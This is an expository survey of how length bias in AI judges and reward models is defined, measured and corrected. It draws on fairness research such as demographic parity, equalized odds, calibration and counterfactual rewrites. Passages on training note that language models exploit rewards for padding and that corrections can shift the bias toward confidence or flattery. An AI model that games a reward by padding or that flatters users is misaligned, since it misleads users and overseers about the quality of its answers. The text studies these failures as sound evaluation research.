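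| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, length-sensitive | Failures, length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.622 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Balanced data | 0.591 | −0.11 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| ODIN | 0.579 | −0.07 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Adaptive | 0.632 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Both baselines nearly removed the correlation and lost three to four points of accuracy. Their failures on length-sensitive comparisons more than doubled, which Bu and colleagues interpret as overcorrection. The adaptive model had the highest accuracy and the correlation closest to zero. It could still use length on particular questions, so a near-zero correlation overall does not show that a judge ignores length.

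The failure rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because the two groups depend on which answer people chose rather than what the question needed. A request for a detailed explanation counts as length-neutral if the person preferred the shorter answer. A judge that always picked the longer answer would therefore fail every length-neutral comparison and almost no length-sensitive ones. Reducing any judge's reliance on length will tend to move failures from the length-neutral group to the length-sensitive group, even if length never affected quality.

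Overall accuracy avoids this circularity, but it counts every human choice as correct. If the people who made the comparisons overvalued length, a better judge would disagree with them more often and appear less accurate. The two baselines' lower accuracy is therefore consistent with overcorrection but doesn't prove it.

Bu and colleagues provide some evidence that doesn't rely on the two groups. They lengthened or shortened answers from online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice to see how much each reward model's accuracy depended on length. The ordinary model's accuracy depended heavily on length in every forum, and ODIN's depended on it much less. The adaptive model's accuracy tended to depend more on length in forums where length correlated more strongly with human ratings.

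They then used each reward model to train a language model. The language model trained with the ordinary reward model gave answers averaging 261 tokens, compared with 125 for balanced data, 206 for ODIN and 228 for the adaptive method. GPT-4o judged each of the other three models' answers against the ordinary model's. The adaptive method won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, ODIN won 28% and lost 31%, and balanced data won 25% and lost 45%. GPT-4o may itself favor longer answers, which would hurt the balanced-data model most because its answers were the shortest.

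The adaptive method was also more accurate than the ordinary reward model on a dataset of conversations, but it was less accurate on a dataset of programming questions (0.591 against 0.607) and slightly less accurate on WebGPT with two other base models. It beat both baselines in all four tests, so the evidence that uniform correction loses accuracy is stronger than the evidence that the adaptive method improves on no correction.

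### Correlation among answers to the same question

A correlation across a whole dataset includes answers to different questions, but in training, a reward model is usually used to compare answers to the same question. Suppose scores rise by one point per 100 words across a dataset, mostly because some questions attract both longer answers and higher scores. Among answers to any one question, they rise by only 0.2 points per 100 words. Subtracting the overall trend removes the correlation in the dataset, but scores for answers to the same question then fall by 0.8 points per 100 words.

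Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect when they applied Huang and colleagues' correction to five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the overall correlation with length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four most advanced models all favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models favored longer answers, and the four advanced models did so more strongly than before.

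They then had each reward model pick the best of several answers. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in two cases and lowered it in two others. On GSM8K, it reduced the accuracy of the chosen answers by 3.6 points in one case. A developer who checked only the overall correlation would have missed these failures.

A judge with no preference for length among answers to the same question can still respond to other irrelevant features, which makes bias substitution possible. In Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment, the bias shifted from length to confidence, and the strongest length penalty cut accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the drop.

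Flattery might be another substitute. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that took the user's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor such replies, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

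Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on which answers a language model tends to produce, and two models can respond differently to the same corrected reward. The researchers recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or using that reward to select its answers, and then measuring quality and other features such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published correction studies they surveyed reported all the evidence needed to show that its correction worked.

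### The case for parity

Scores should clearly ignore some features, such as the order in which the judge reads the answers. An answer doesn't become better because the judge reads it first, so any effect of order is bias, and nobody needs to measure quality to establish that. The six judges that Ye and colleagues tested kept their verdicts in only 57% to 83% of cases when the two answers swapped places, compared with 86% to 93% when nothing changed.

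The case for parity is less obvious for length, but parity has practical advantages. It is simple to check and impose because it requires only scores and lengths. Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. A definition that refers to quality needs a measure of quality, usually human preference, which may contain the bias the developer wants to remove.

Parity can also make a judge harder to game. If longer answers to the same question score no higher on average, a language model gains little by adding length for its own sake. In the worked example, padding a short answer raises its score from Judge 1 by 0.8 points, but after the correction it lowers the score by 2.6. During training, a model repeatedly exploits any reward for padding, but it has no such easy gain when the judge undervalues useful length. A developer who expects heavy padding and has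 no reliable measure of quality might therefore choose Judge 3 over Judge 1, even though Judge 3 undervalues a useful long answer by 1.5 points and Judge 1 overvalues it by only 1.3.

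## Requiring equal scores at equal quality

Parity counts a judge as biased even when it scores long answers higher because they are better. A less strict definition compares only answers that are equally good. On this definition, a judge is unbiased if its scores don't vary with length among answers of the same quality:

average score of long answers of quality q = average score of short answers of quality q, for every q

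A perfect judge fails parity in the worked example but always meets this requirement.

### Equalized odds and fair test questions

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the same requirement for decisions about people and called it equalized odds. Suppose a bank predicts who will repay a loan. Among applicants who would repay, the bank must approve the same share in every group, and the same must hold among applicants who would default. For numerical scores, equalized odds is stricter than the equation above, because it requires the whole distribution of scores to match across groups at each outcome.

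Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and an equal share of unqualified applicants from another. Similarly, a judge could achieve parity by scoring long answers carefully and short ones at random. Equalized odds rules this out because random scoring would give good short answers lower scores than equally good long ones.

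Educational testers had reached similar definitions decades earlier. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces equalized odds to a 1976 article by Petersen and Novick. A related idea, differential item functioning, applies to single test questions. Under Scheuneman's 1979 definition, a question is unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. One group may still do better on the question because more of its members know the subject. That is a real difference in ability, just as the long answers in the worked example really are better by 2.1 points on average.

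Sachdeva and Boudol used this approach in *Rating the Raters* (2026) to examine LLMs that rate social media comments for hate speech. They fixed each comment's hatefulness at a level estimated from human ratings, then estimated whether each of nine LLMs was stricter or more lenient when a comment targeted a particular group. Of 126 combinations of LLM and target group, 82 showed a statistically significant difference. For example, all nine LLMs rated comments targeting Muslims as hateful more readily than the human-based level predicted. The comparison allows for the possibility that comments about some groups really are more hateful, but it can't show whether the LLMs or the human raters were mistaken.

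### The four judges at equal quality

In the worked example, each judge's score is quality plus an error. The table gives this formula and, at three levels of quality, the average score of long answers minus that of short ones.

| | Score | Gap at Q = 1 | Gap at Q = 2 | Gap at Q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Q + 1.3L | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Judge 2 | Q + L | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Judge 3 | Q − 1.5L | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
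| Judge 4 | Q − K | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

For Judges 1 to 3, the gap equals the amount by which the judge misjudges length. This improves on parity, which gave Judge 3 the smallest gap of the four.

The result for Judge 4 is misleading, because the judge's only fault is that it gives one point too few for correctness. At a quality of 2, 46% of long answers are correct, compared with 83% of short ones. A long answer gets 1.5 points for its length, so it can reach 2 without being correct, whereas a short one usually can't. On average, Judge 4 scores these long answers 0.46 points too low and the short ones 0.83 points too low, which leaves the long ones 0.37 points ahead. A developer who saw this gap might reduce the judge's reward for length, even though that reward is correct.

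The problem arises because length and correctness both raise quality. Long answers are more often correct overall, but among answers of equal quality, the longer ones are less often correct. Any judge that gives correctness too little weight will then appear to favor length.

Different faults involving length can also produce the same gap. Suppose a judge gives no bonus for length itself but counts information at 1.65 times its worth. In the worked example, its scores would be identical to Judge 1's. Hardt and colleagues prove a more general result with two lending scenarios. In one, the score that best predicts repayment uses group membership directly. In the other, it uses only income, which determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between groups. They choose numbers that give groups, outcomes and scores the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so no test based on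 those three variables can tell the scenarios apart, even though using income seems easier to defend.

Test developers face the same limit. According to *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), differential item functioning indicates only potential bias. If researchers find a gap between boys and girls on a question about basketball, for instance, they still have to look for a cause, such as different experience of the sport.

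### The conflict with calibration

Someone who sees only a judge's score wants to know how good the answer is. A judge is calibrated if a given score corresponds to the same average quality for long and short answers. When long and short answers differ in average quality, an imperfect judge generally can't both be calibrated and give equal scores at equal quality.

The conflict is easiest to see for a judge that simply accepts or rejects answers as correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives an identity that links four quantities:

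false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of answers that are correct. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, the miss rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

In the worked example, suppose the judge has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both long and short answers. The table shows the results for 100 answers of each length.

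| | Correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 70 | 56 | 30 | 14 | 0.47 |
| Short | 40 | 32 | 60 | 8 | 0.13 |

An accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it is long or short, but a wrong answer is about 3.5 times as likely to be accepted if it is long. The alternative is to equalize the error rates, as the 80% accurate check described earlier does, but then a long answer that passes is more likely to be correct than a short one that passes.

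Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both findings could hold because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones.

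Numerical scores produce the same conflict. The judge that can't check correctness but uses length as evidence of it is calibrated, because its score is the average quality of answers that look the same to it. Yet among answers of quality 2, it scores long ones 1.34 points higher than short ones, a slightly larger gap than Judge 1's. If it stopped using length as evidence of correctness, the gap would shrink to 0.74. The remaining gap arises because the judge gives right and wrong answers the same credit for correctness, a more extreme version of Judge 4's fault.

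The conflict shrinks as the judge becomes more accurate. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe how Darlington compared several criteria in 1971 by expressing them as correlations. If r(L, Q) is the correlation between length and quality, and r(Q, S) that between quality and score, two of his criteria for the correlation between length and score are

- equal scores at equal quality: r(L, S) = r(L, Q) × r(Q, S)
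- calibration: r(L, S) = r(L, Q) / r(Q, S)

These conditions match the full requirements when the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.2 with quality, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Equal scores at equal quality then requires a correlation of 0.1 between length and score, while equal quality at equal scores requires 0.4. If the correlation between score and quality rises to 0.9, the required values become 0.18 and 0.22. Parity requires zero in both cases.

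Which requirement matters more depends on how the judge's scores are used. Calibration helps a reader decide how far to trust an answer. In training, unequal false positive rates matter more, because a model that doesn't know the answer can raise its chance of a reward by writing a longer response.

### Long and short solutions to the same problem

Testing for equal scores at equal quality requires answers that differ in length but not in quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a correct solution can be short or long. For each problem, they had a small language model write a correct solution (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). They then told the same model to lengthen the correct solution while keeping the same answer, which produced versions averaging 477 words.

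Their stated target is "the absence of length-driven reward differences when answer correctness is held fixed". They measured how often five reward models preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one. They argue that an unbiased model should do so equally often whether the correct solution is concise or verbose. The last column shows the result for verbose solutions after a correction.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Verbose, corrected |
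|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length. Its 83.7% accuracy on verbose solutions therefore reflects a preference for length rather than an ability to recognize correct mathematics. The four newer models penalized verbosity, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy fell by 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to training data selected to remove the preference for length. This is consistent with the overcorrection Bu and colleagues reported.

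However, two correct solutions may not be equally good. The verbose one might explain the method better, or it might make the method harder to follow. In the worked example, padding the correct answer lowers its quality by half a point, so its lead over a wrong answer of the same original length falls from 2 points to 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge with exactly the right weights would then choose the correct answer 82% of the time instead of 88%. An unbiased judge can therefore lose some accuracy, and Skywork-Llama-8B's drop of 7.5 percentage points is weak evidence of bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B's drop is much harder to explain without bias.

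To correct the models, Fein and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for verbose and concise solutions, then removed that component before the model computed its score. They used the same method on a preference for unhedged answers. The length correction narrowed the gap in all five models. It barely changed accuracy on concise solutions, except in DeBERTa, where accuracy fell by about four points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

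### Translations of equal quality

Translation provides another way to hold quality constant, because the source text limits what a good answer can contain. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied models that score translations without a correct version for comparison. They define bias at a given length as the average predicted quality minus the true quality. A judge is therefore unbiased by length if translations of equal true quality get the same average score at every length.

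With translations of mixed quality, comparing average errors at each length can give a different result. For example, Judge 4 undervalues long answers more than short ones on average, so it appears biased against length, even though it appears biased in favor of length at equal quality.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues joined consecutive segments of professionally revised translations into passages of one to five segments and treated them all as error-free. All six scoring models still scored five-segment passages lower than single segments in all ten languages. The drops ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale, on which a minor error deducts 4 points. Undetected errors might explain some of the smaller drops, but the largest would require more than three minor errors in the four added segments.

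For one of the models, MetricX-24 QE, Zhang and colleagues traced the penalty to the training data, which contained few long passages without errors. The model had learned to predict more errors in longer text. This is the kind of statistical discrimination Phelps described, and it shows how a correct generalization about the training data can lead to unequal scores for equally good translations. Larger versions of the model were not reliably less biased. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments.

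A second experiment varied the wording instead of the amount of content. A language model paraphrased each translation, and the researchers selected pairs of paraphrases that scored similarly on an automatic metric that compares translations with a reference. Two professional translators then judged each pair without being told which version was meant to be shorter. The researchers rejected 92 pairs and kept the 1,759 that both translators considered equal in quality.

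The penalty for length was much less consistent here. Averaged across languages, the three models trained to score translations preferred the shorter version in 50% to 60% of pairs. Two small LLM judges did so in close to 50% of pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 41% of pairs translated from English and 42% of pairs translated into English. A judge can therefore penalize long texts and still prefer the wordier of two equivalent versions, so a single figure for "length bias" could hide two opposite effects.

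### Splitting accuracy by the preferred answer

Many benchmarks record only which of two answers people preferred, so researchers can't match answers by quality. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, instead divide the comparisons into two groups. They studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. In one group, people preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one that goes further beyond a minimal reply. In the other, they preferred the less informative one, presumably because it was more accurate. GPT-4o decided which answer was more informative without seeing the image. The measure is then

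informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when they preferred the less informative one

As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people in 85.3% of comparisons in the first case and 26.3% in the second, so its informativeness bias was 59 percentage points. Its length bias, measured the same way, was 33 points. When Zou and colleagues restricted the benchmark to answers of similar length, GPT-4o's informativeness bias was still 45 points, so a preference for length explains only part of that bias.

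They argue that an unbiased judge should score close to zero, but this doesn't follow. Suppose a judge in the worked example compares a long answer with a short one that has the same other merit, and its verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to true quality. The short answer is better only when it is correct and the long one is wrong, and then by half a point, so the judge chooses it 62% of the time. When the long answer is better, it leads by 1.5 or 3.5 points, and the judge chooses it 89% of the time. Because the comparisons are closer when the short answer is better, the measure would give this judge a bias of 27 percentage points even though the judge weighs everything correctly.

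GPT-4o's 26.3% is stronger evidence of a fault, because a judge with the right weights and random errors should be right more than half the time in both groups. But the fault may be in how the judge assesses correctness. Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one point, so it made little use of the evidence needed to check the answers. Zou and colleagues found that judges often chose a wrong answer to a question they answered correctly when asked directly. Like Judge 4, a judge that neglects correctness will appear to overvalue whatever else makes answers good.

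Their remedy supports this interpretation. The judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a reference, then compares the original answers with it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% when the less informative answer was better, and from 85.3% to 90.1% when the more informative one was. If the judge had merely given informativeness less weight, its accuracy would probably have fallen when the more informative answer was better.

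### When quality is measured with error

All these tests depend on a measure of quality, usually a human rating. Random errors in the ratings can make an unbiased judge look biased. Suppose a long answer and a short one receive the same rating. Long answers in the worked example are better on average, so the long answer's rating is more likely to be too low and the short one's too high. The long answer is therefore probably better, and a perfect judge would score it higher.

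By Phelps's formula, if the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the gap is about (1 − 0.8) × 2.1, or 0.4 points. A perfect judge would appear to favor length by that amount, and a judge that undervalued long answers by 0.4 points would appear unbiased. Averaging several independent ratings of each answer would reduce the error.

Averaging doesn't help if the raters share a bias. Suppose they all give long answers one point too many. Judge 2 makes the same mistake, so it would pass the test, and a perfect judge would appear to undervalue long answers by a point. Zou and colleagues face the same problem because they treat human preferences as unbiased when calculating their measure, although they also corrected labelling errors in the benchmarks by hand.

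Some methods estimate quality without human ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats quality as a hidden variable that an LLM judge's scores reflect with random noise. It estimates quality from the judge's scores under several versions of the same prompt, such as a paraphrase or one with a typo. This method can show whether the judge is consistent, but if the judge favors long answers under every version, that preference becomes part of the estimated quality.

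Educational testers have a similar difficulty. As Hutchinson and Mitchell note, the best available measure of the ability a question tests is often the score on the whole test. Test developers try to estimate ability from anchor items, which are questions they believe treat the groups equally. But if every question favors the same group to the same extent, people from different groups with equal scores no longer have equal ability, and no single question stands out as biased.

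## Changing only the feature and watching the score

To test the causal effect of length, researchers change the length of an answer and record how its score changes. They don't have to match different answers by quality, and differences between writers don't affect the result because both versions come from the same answer.

### The average treatment effect

In a drug trial, the treatment is the drug. Here it is length, and the average treatment effect is the mean change in score over a set of answers:

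average treatment effect = average of (score of the long version − score of the short version)

Each answer exists in only one version, so we can't directly compare its scores at two lengths. The naive method, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls it, subtracts the average score of existing short answers from that of existing long ones. In the worked example, this overstates the effect of length because long answers are more often correct. It gives 3.4 points for Judge 1 instead of the true 2.8, and 0.6 for Judge 3, which ignores length.

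The effect can also depend on the starting point. Reber and colleagues distinguish the average effect for answers that have the feature, measured by removing it, from the average effect for answers that lack it, measured by adding it. The two are equal in the worked example, but with a real judge, expanding a terse answer might change the score a lot while trimming a full one hardly changes it.

### Rewriting an answer twice

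Reber and colleagues use GPT-4o to create the missing version, instructing it to make an answer longer or shorter but "change *nothing* else". GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies formatting, and a judge may score the answer higher for those changes. Anyone comparing the original with its rewrite would then mistake the effect of the corrections for an effect of length.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) adds a second rewrite. GPT-4o turns a short answer into a long one, then back into a short one. For a long original, it writes the short version first and then a new long one. RATE compares the scores of the two rewrites and leaves out the original. GPT-4o tidies the text in both rewrites, so the effect of tidying on the scores cancels out.

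Suppose Judge 1 takes half a point off every short answer in the worked example for typos, and the rewriter corrects them all. Lengthening a short answer then raises its score by 3.3 points, which is half a point too much. Shortening the long rewrite lowers the score by 2.8 points, which is the true effect of length.

One of the paper's samples, a casual, mostly uncapitalized forum reply about the history of first-person shooter games, shows the same pattern. A reward model gave the original 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and a second rewrite that shortened the text again 0.147. Comparing the first two scores suggests that length added 0.038, while comparing the last two suggests it added 0.007, about a fifth as much.

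Reber and colleagues prove that RATE's estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it lengthens an answer as when it shortens one. The second is that the judge's score is a sum of two parts, one for the features that rewriting changes by accident and one for everything else. A judge that deducted more for typos in long answers than in short ones would violate the second assumption.

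To test RATE, the researchers chose a feature that should make almost no difference to a reward model: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The reward model scored one review −7.6 after they added typos to 30% of its words. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, correctly suggests that it has no effect. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it.

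A second test measured the effect of length on a classifier that detects whether a review is favorable, which length should hardly affect. The researchers selected reviews so that the favorable ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this correlation grew, the naive estimate of length's effect rose and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues found that the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness in leading reward models. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. They also examined a reward model from the company NCSOFT, which had tried to remove several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimates, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started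 to penalize complexity.

These results are good evidence that many published comparisons exaggerate how strongly judges respond to length. They don't show that the judges respond correctly, because RATE measures only the score. A small effect could still be too large if the longer versions are no better, or too small if they are much better. Reber and colleagues also note that we can't infer from a reward model's sensitivity to a feature how a language model trained on its scores will behave.

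### Elaborating and padding

Their definition of the treatment effect requires two answers that are identical except for the feature. No such pair exists for length. If a 100-word answer contains ten facts, a 200-word version can keep the same ten facts at half the density, or keep the same density by including 20 facts, but it can't match the original in both information and density.

Length has no single effect on Judge 1's score, because changing an answer's length means changing its words, which can also change its content. An answer can be made longer by elaborating, which adds information, or by padding, which doesn't. In the worked example, elaborating a short answer raises Judge 1's score by 2.8 points and the answer's quality by 1.5, while padding it raises the score by 0.8 and lowers the quality by 0.5.

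A good judge should raise its score when elaboration adds useful information and lower it for padding, so the right score change isn't zero for either edit. Judge 3 responds to neither, so it undervalues elaboration by 1.5 points and overvalues padding by 0.5. To find the right score changes for a real judge, researchers would need people to read the same rewrites and say how much better or worse they are than the originals.

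RATE's estimate for length could correspond to either edit, depending on what the second rewrite removes. If GPT-4o elaborates a short answer and then removes the new information when it shortens the answer, the estimate for Judge 1 is 2.8. If it keeps the new information and only cuts words, both rewrites contain that information and its effect cancels, so the estimate is 0.8.

At least one of the paper's samples looks like the second case. The original is a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, and one item says only that smaller form factors are available. The final version, meant to be short again, explains that these drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. When such details survive the shortening, RATE's estimate leaves out the effect of some of the information that a longer answer normally adds. Some of the gap between the naive estimates and RATE's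 may therefore reflect information that the judge was right to reward.

### Can a feature change on its own?

Research on discrimination has produced a more general objection to this kind of test. In an audit study, researchers send employers job applications that are alike except for a signal of race, such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. Many social scientists interpret the difference as the causal effect of race. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that this interpretation misunderstands what race is.

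Kohler-Hausmann objects to the causal interpretation, which assumes two candidates can be identical apart from race. She argues that race is a system of social meanings that shapes how an employer understands everything else about a candidate, so the same credentials may not mean the same thing for candidates of different races. She compares this to measuring the effect of being Germany rather than Uruguay. To isolate that effect, a researcher would have to strip away each country's history, institutions, language and culture, and it's unclear what "being Germany" would then refer to. She concludes that detecting discrimination requires an account of what makes up the category and a moral theory of what is fair given that account.

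Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make the same objection to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* These graphs assume modularity, which means that someone can change one causal link and leave the others as they were. The assumption suits separate, successive events, such as throwing a rock and the window breaking. It doesn't suit a water molecule and its atoms, because the atoms make up the molecule rather than cause it. Removing a hydrogen atom produces a different substance, a hydroxide ion, rather than a modified water molecule.

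Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to religion. A graph might show being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ. Under modularity, every Catholic could switch to Saturday services at a temple, and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and have all its other effects. They find this absurd, because such practices and beliefs are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They accept that an individual Catholic may skip Mass, but their claim is about the category. They argue that race and sex work the same way.

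Part of this objection applies to text. The words of a finished answer fix both its length and its information, so the length doesn't produce the information. The worked example's arrow from length to information makes sense only as a claim about writing, where someone decides to write more and then finds more to say. The objection is strongest for broad features such as helpfulness, whose effect Reber and colleagues also estimated. An answer is helpful because it is relevant, correct and clear, so an editor can't make it more helpful while leaving those qualities unchanged.

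Kohler-Hausmann's point about interpretation also has a parallel in answer length. The same warning about side effects may stand out in a three-sentence answer and be missed in a page of text. Adding words can change what a reader takes from the words already there. A judge that accounted for this would not score an answer as a simple sum of separate features.

The objection is weaker for length than for race or religion, because length and information can vary separately. An editor can double the number of words without adding a fact, or add a fact while cutting words. The moral side of the argument doesn't apply to length, because it rests on how societies built racial categories through slavery, segregation and unequal treatment.

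Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, answers the objection that some variables cannot be manipulated, and the answer also applies to text. Often the problem is that there are too many different ways to manipulate them. "Changing race" could mean changing a person's appearance, how others see that person in a particular setting, or the society the person lives in. Each is a different experiment with a different result. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by naming the intervention, but they must then explain why it suits their question.

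For an AI judge, the editing instruction can specify the intervention. Researchers can use "Add filler but no new facts" to test whether a judge rewards extra words alone, and "Add relevant details" to test whether it gives information the right weight. Reber and colleagues similarly observe that changing the rewriting instruction changes the feature under study. Researchers should therefore report the effect of the specific edit ("padding raised the score by 0.8") instead of an effect of length in general. Specifying the edit answers the objection that the question is meaningless, but it leaves open which edit reveals bias.

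Weinberger observes that audit studies change the name on an application, which matters because employers take it as a signal of race. Assigning names at random breaks the real link between name and race, but the experiment works as long as employers still read the name as a signal. Padding an answer can likewise test whether a judge treats length as a sign of care. But if the filler is easy to recognize, the judge may penalize it and still reward length in ordinary answers, where padding is harder to spot.

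### Holding content or length fixed

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) treat content and length as two separate factors behind each answer, and ask how the score would change "if the same content were expressed more concisely". They produce two kinds of edited answer. The first changes the length but keeps the meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler. The second changes the content but keeps roughly the same length, for instance by replacing details.

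They also set out rules for deciding when a preference reveals length bias, based on how the judge's preferred answer compares with the one it rejects.

| Content of the preferred answer | Shorter | Same length | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Same | Implausible | Implausible | Length bias |
| Worse | Implausible | Length bias | Length bias |

Two cells in the table are hard to justify. If two answers have the same content, preferring the shorter one is reasonable because it takes less time to read. If a judge prefers worse content at the same length, length can't be the reason. The written definition is narrower than the table, since it covers only a preference for a longer answer with worse content and excludes ties.

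Even the narrower rule can misclassify another fault as length bias. If it ranked answers by overall quality, Judge 4 would count as length-biased for preferring the long wrong answer to the short correct one, although the judge's only fault is undervaluing correctness.

Kim and colleagues apply the idea at scale by looking for preference flips. Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. They condense A to about B's length, or stretch B to about A's, without changing the meaning. If the model now prefers B, they conclude that A originally won because of its length. They repeat this with several edited versions and count the pair as biased if the preference flips in more than half of the comparisons.

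This test has an advantage over tests that count any change of verdict as bias. When the judge originally prefers A, the longer answer, condensing A without losing information makes it better, and padding B makes it worse. A judge that rightly dislikes padding would then prefer A even more strongly, and only a judge that rewards length for its own sake should switch to B.

The researchers sampled 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. A reference reward model showed length bias in 23,651 of the 49,861 pairs they analysed, or 47%. The selection favored pairs in which length might have mattered, so this figure can't be applied to answers in general. It also depends on whether GPT-4o-mini preserved the content of the answers it condensed. A classifier accepted more than 99% of the condensed versions, so either GPT-4o-mini was remarkably good at condensing or the classifier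 missed some losses. If a condensed answer lost something useful, the reward model's change in preference was justified.

Kim and colleagues then retrained reward models on the flipped pairs, with B labeled as better than the condensed A. They added pairs of equally long answers in which one had worse content. The labels for the flipped pairs come from the reference model's changed verdict, without a new human judgment. If that model scored the condensed answer too low, the training data would contain the same error.

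Retraining largely removed one reward model's preference for length, but the results don't show that the model learned to recognize better content. On comparisons where people preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 49% before retraining and 51% after, and its accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 72% to 49%.

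The language models trained on these rewards provide stronger evidence. With the original reward model, the trained model's answers averaged 2,048 in length and won 28.5% of comparisons against a fixed opponent. With the retrained one, the average length fell to 1,118 and the win rate rose to 32.6%. Adjusting for length widened the gap, with win rates of 19.0% for the original and 37.2% for the retrained one. Shortness alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a model trained with ODIN, the two-output method, wrote answers of similar length and won only 11.3%.

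Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes content and length can be cleanly separated. This is reasonable for filler, but less so for an example that explains a point the answer has already made. Such an example adds no new claim, but it may be the reason a reader understands the point.

### Training judges on better and worse versions

A developer can also edit an answer's quality without mentioning length in the instruction. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) do this in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, using a method called Crome. Their causal graph divides an answer's features into causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and the causal attributes.

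Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to list the causal attributes of a good answer to each question. The language model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these attributes, and a reward model learns to prefer the better version. These rewrites often change length as well. To keep the reward model from learning to reward length, the researchers also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so the reward model should learn that their remaining differences don't matter.

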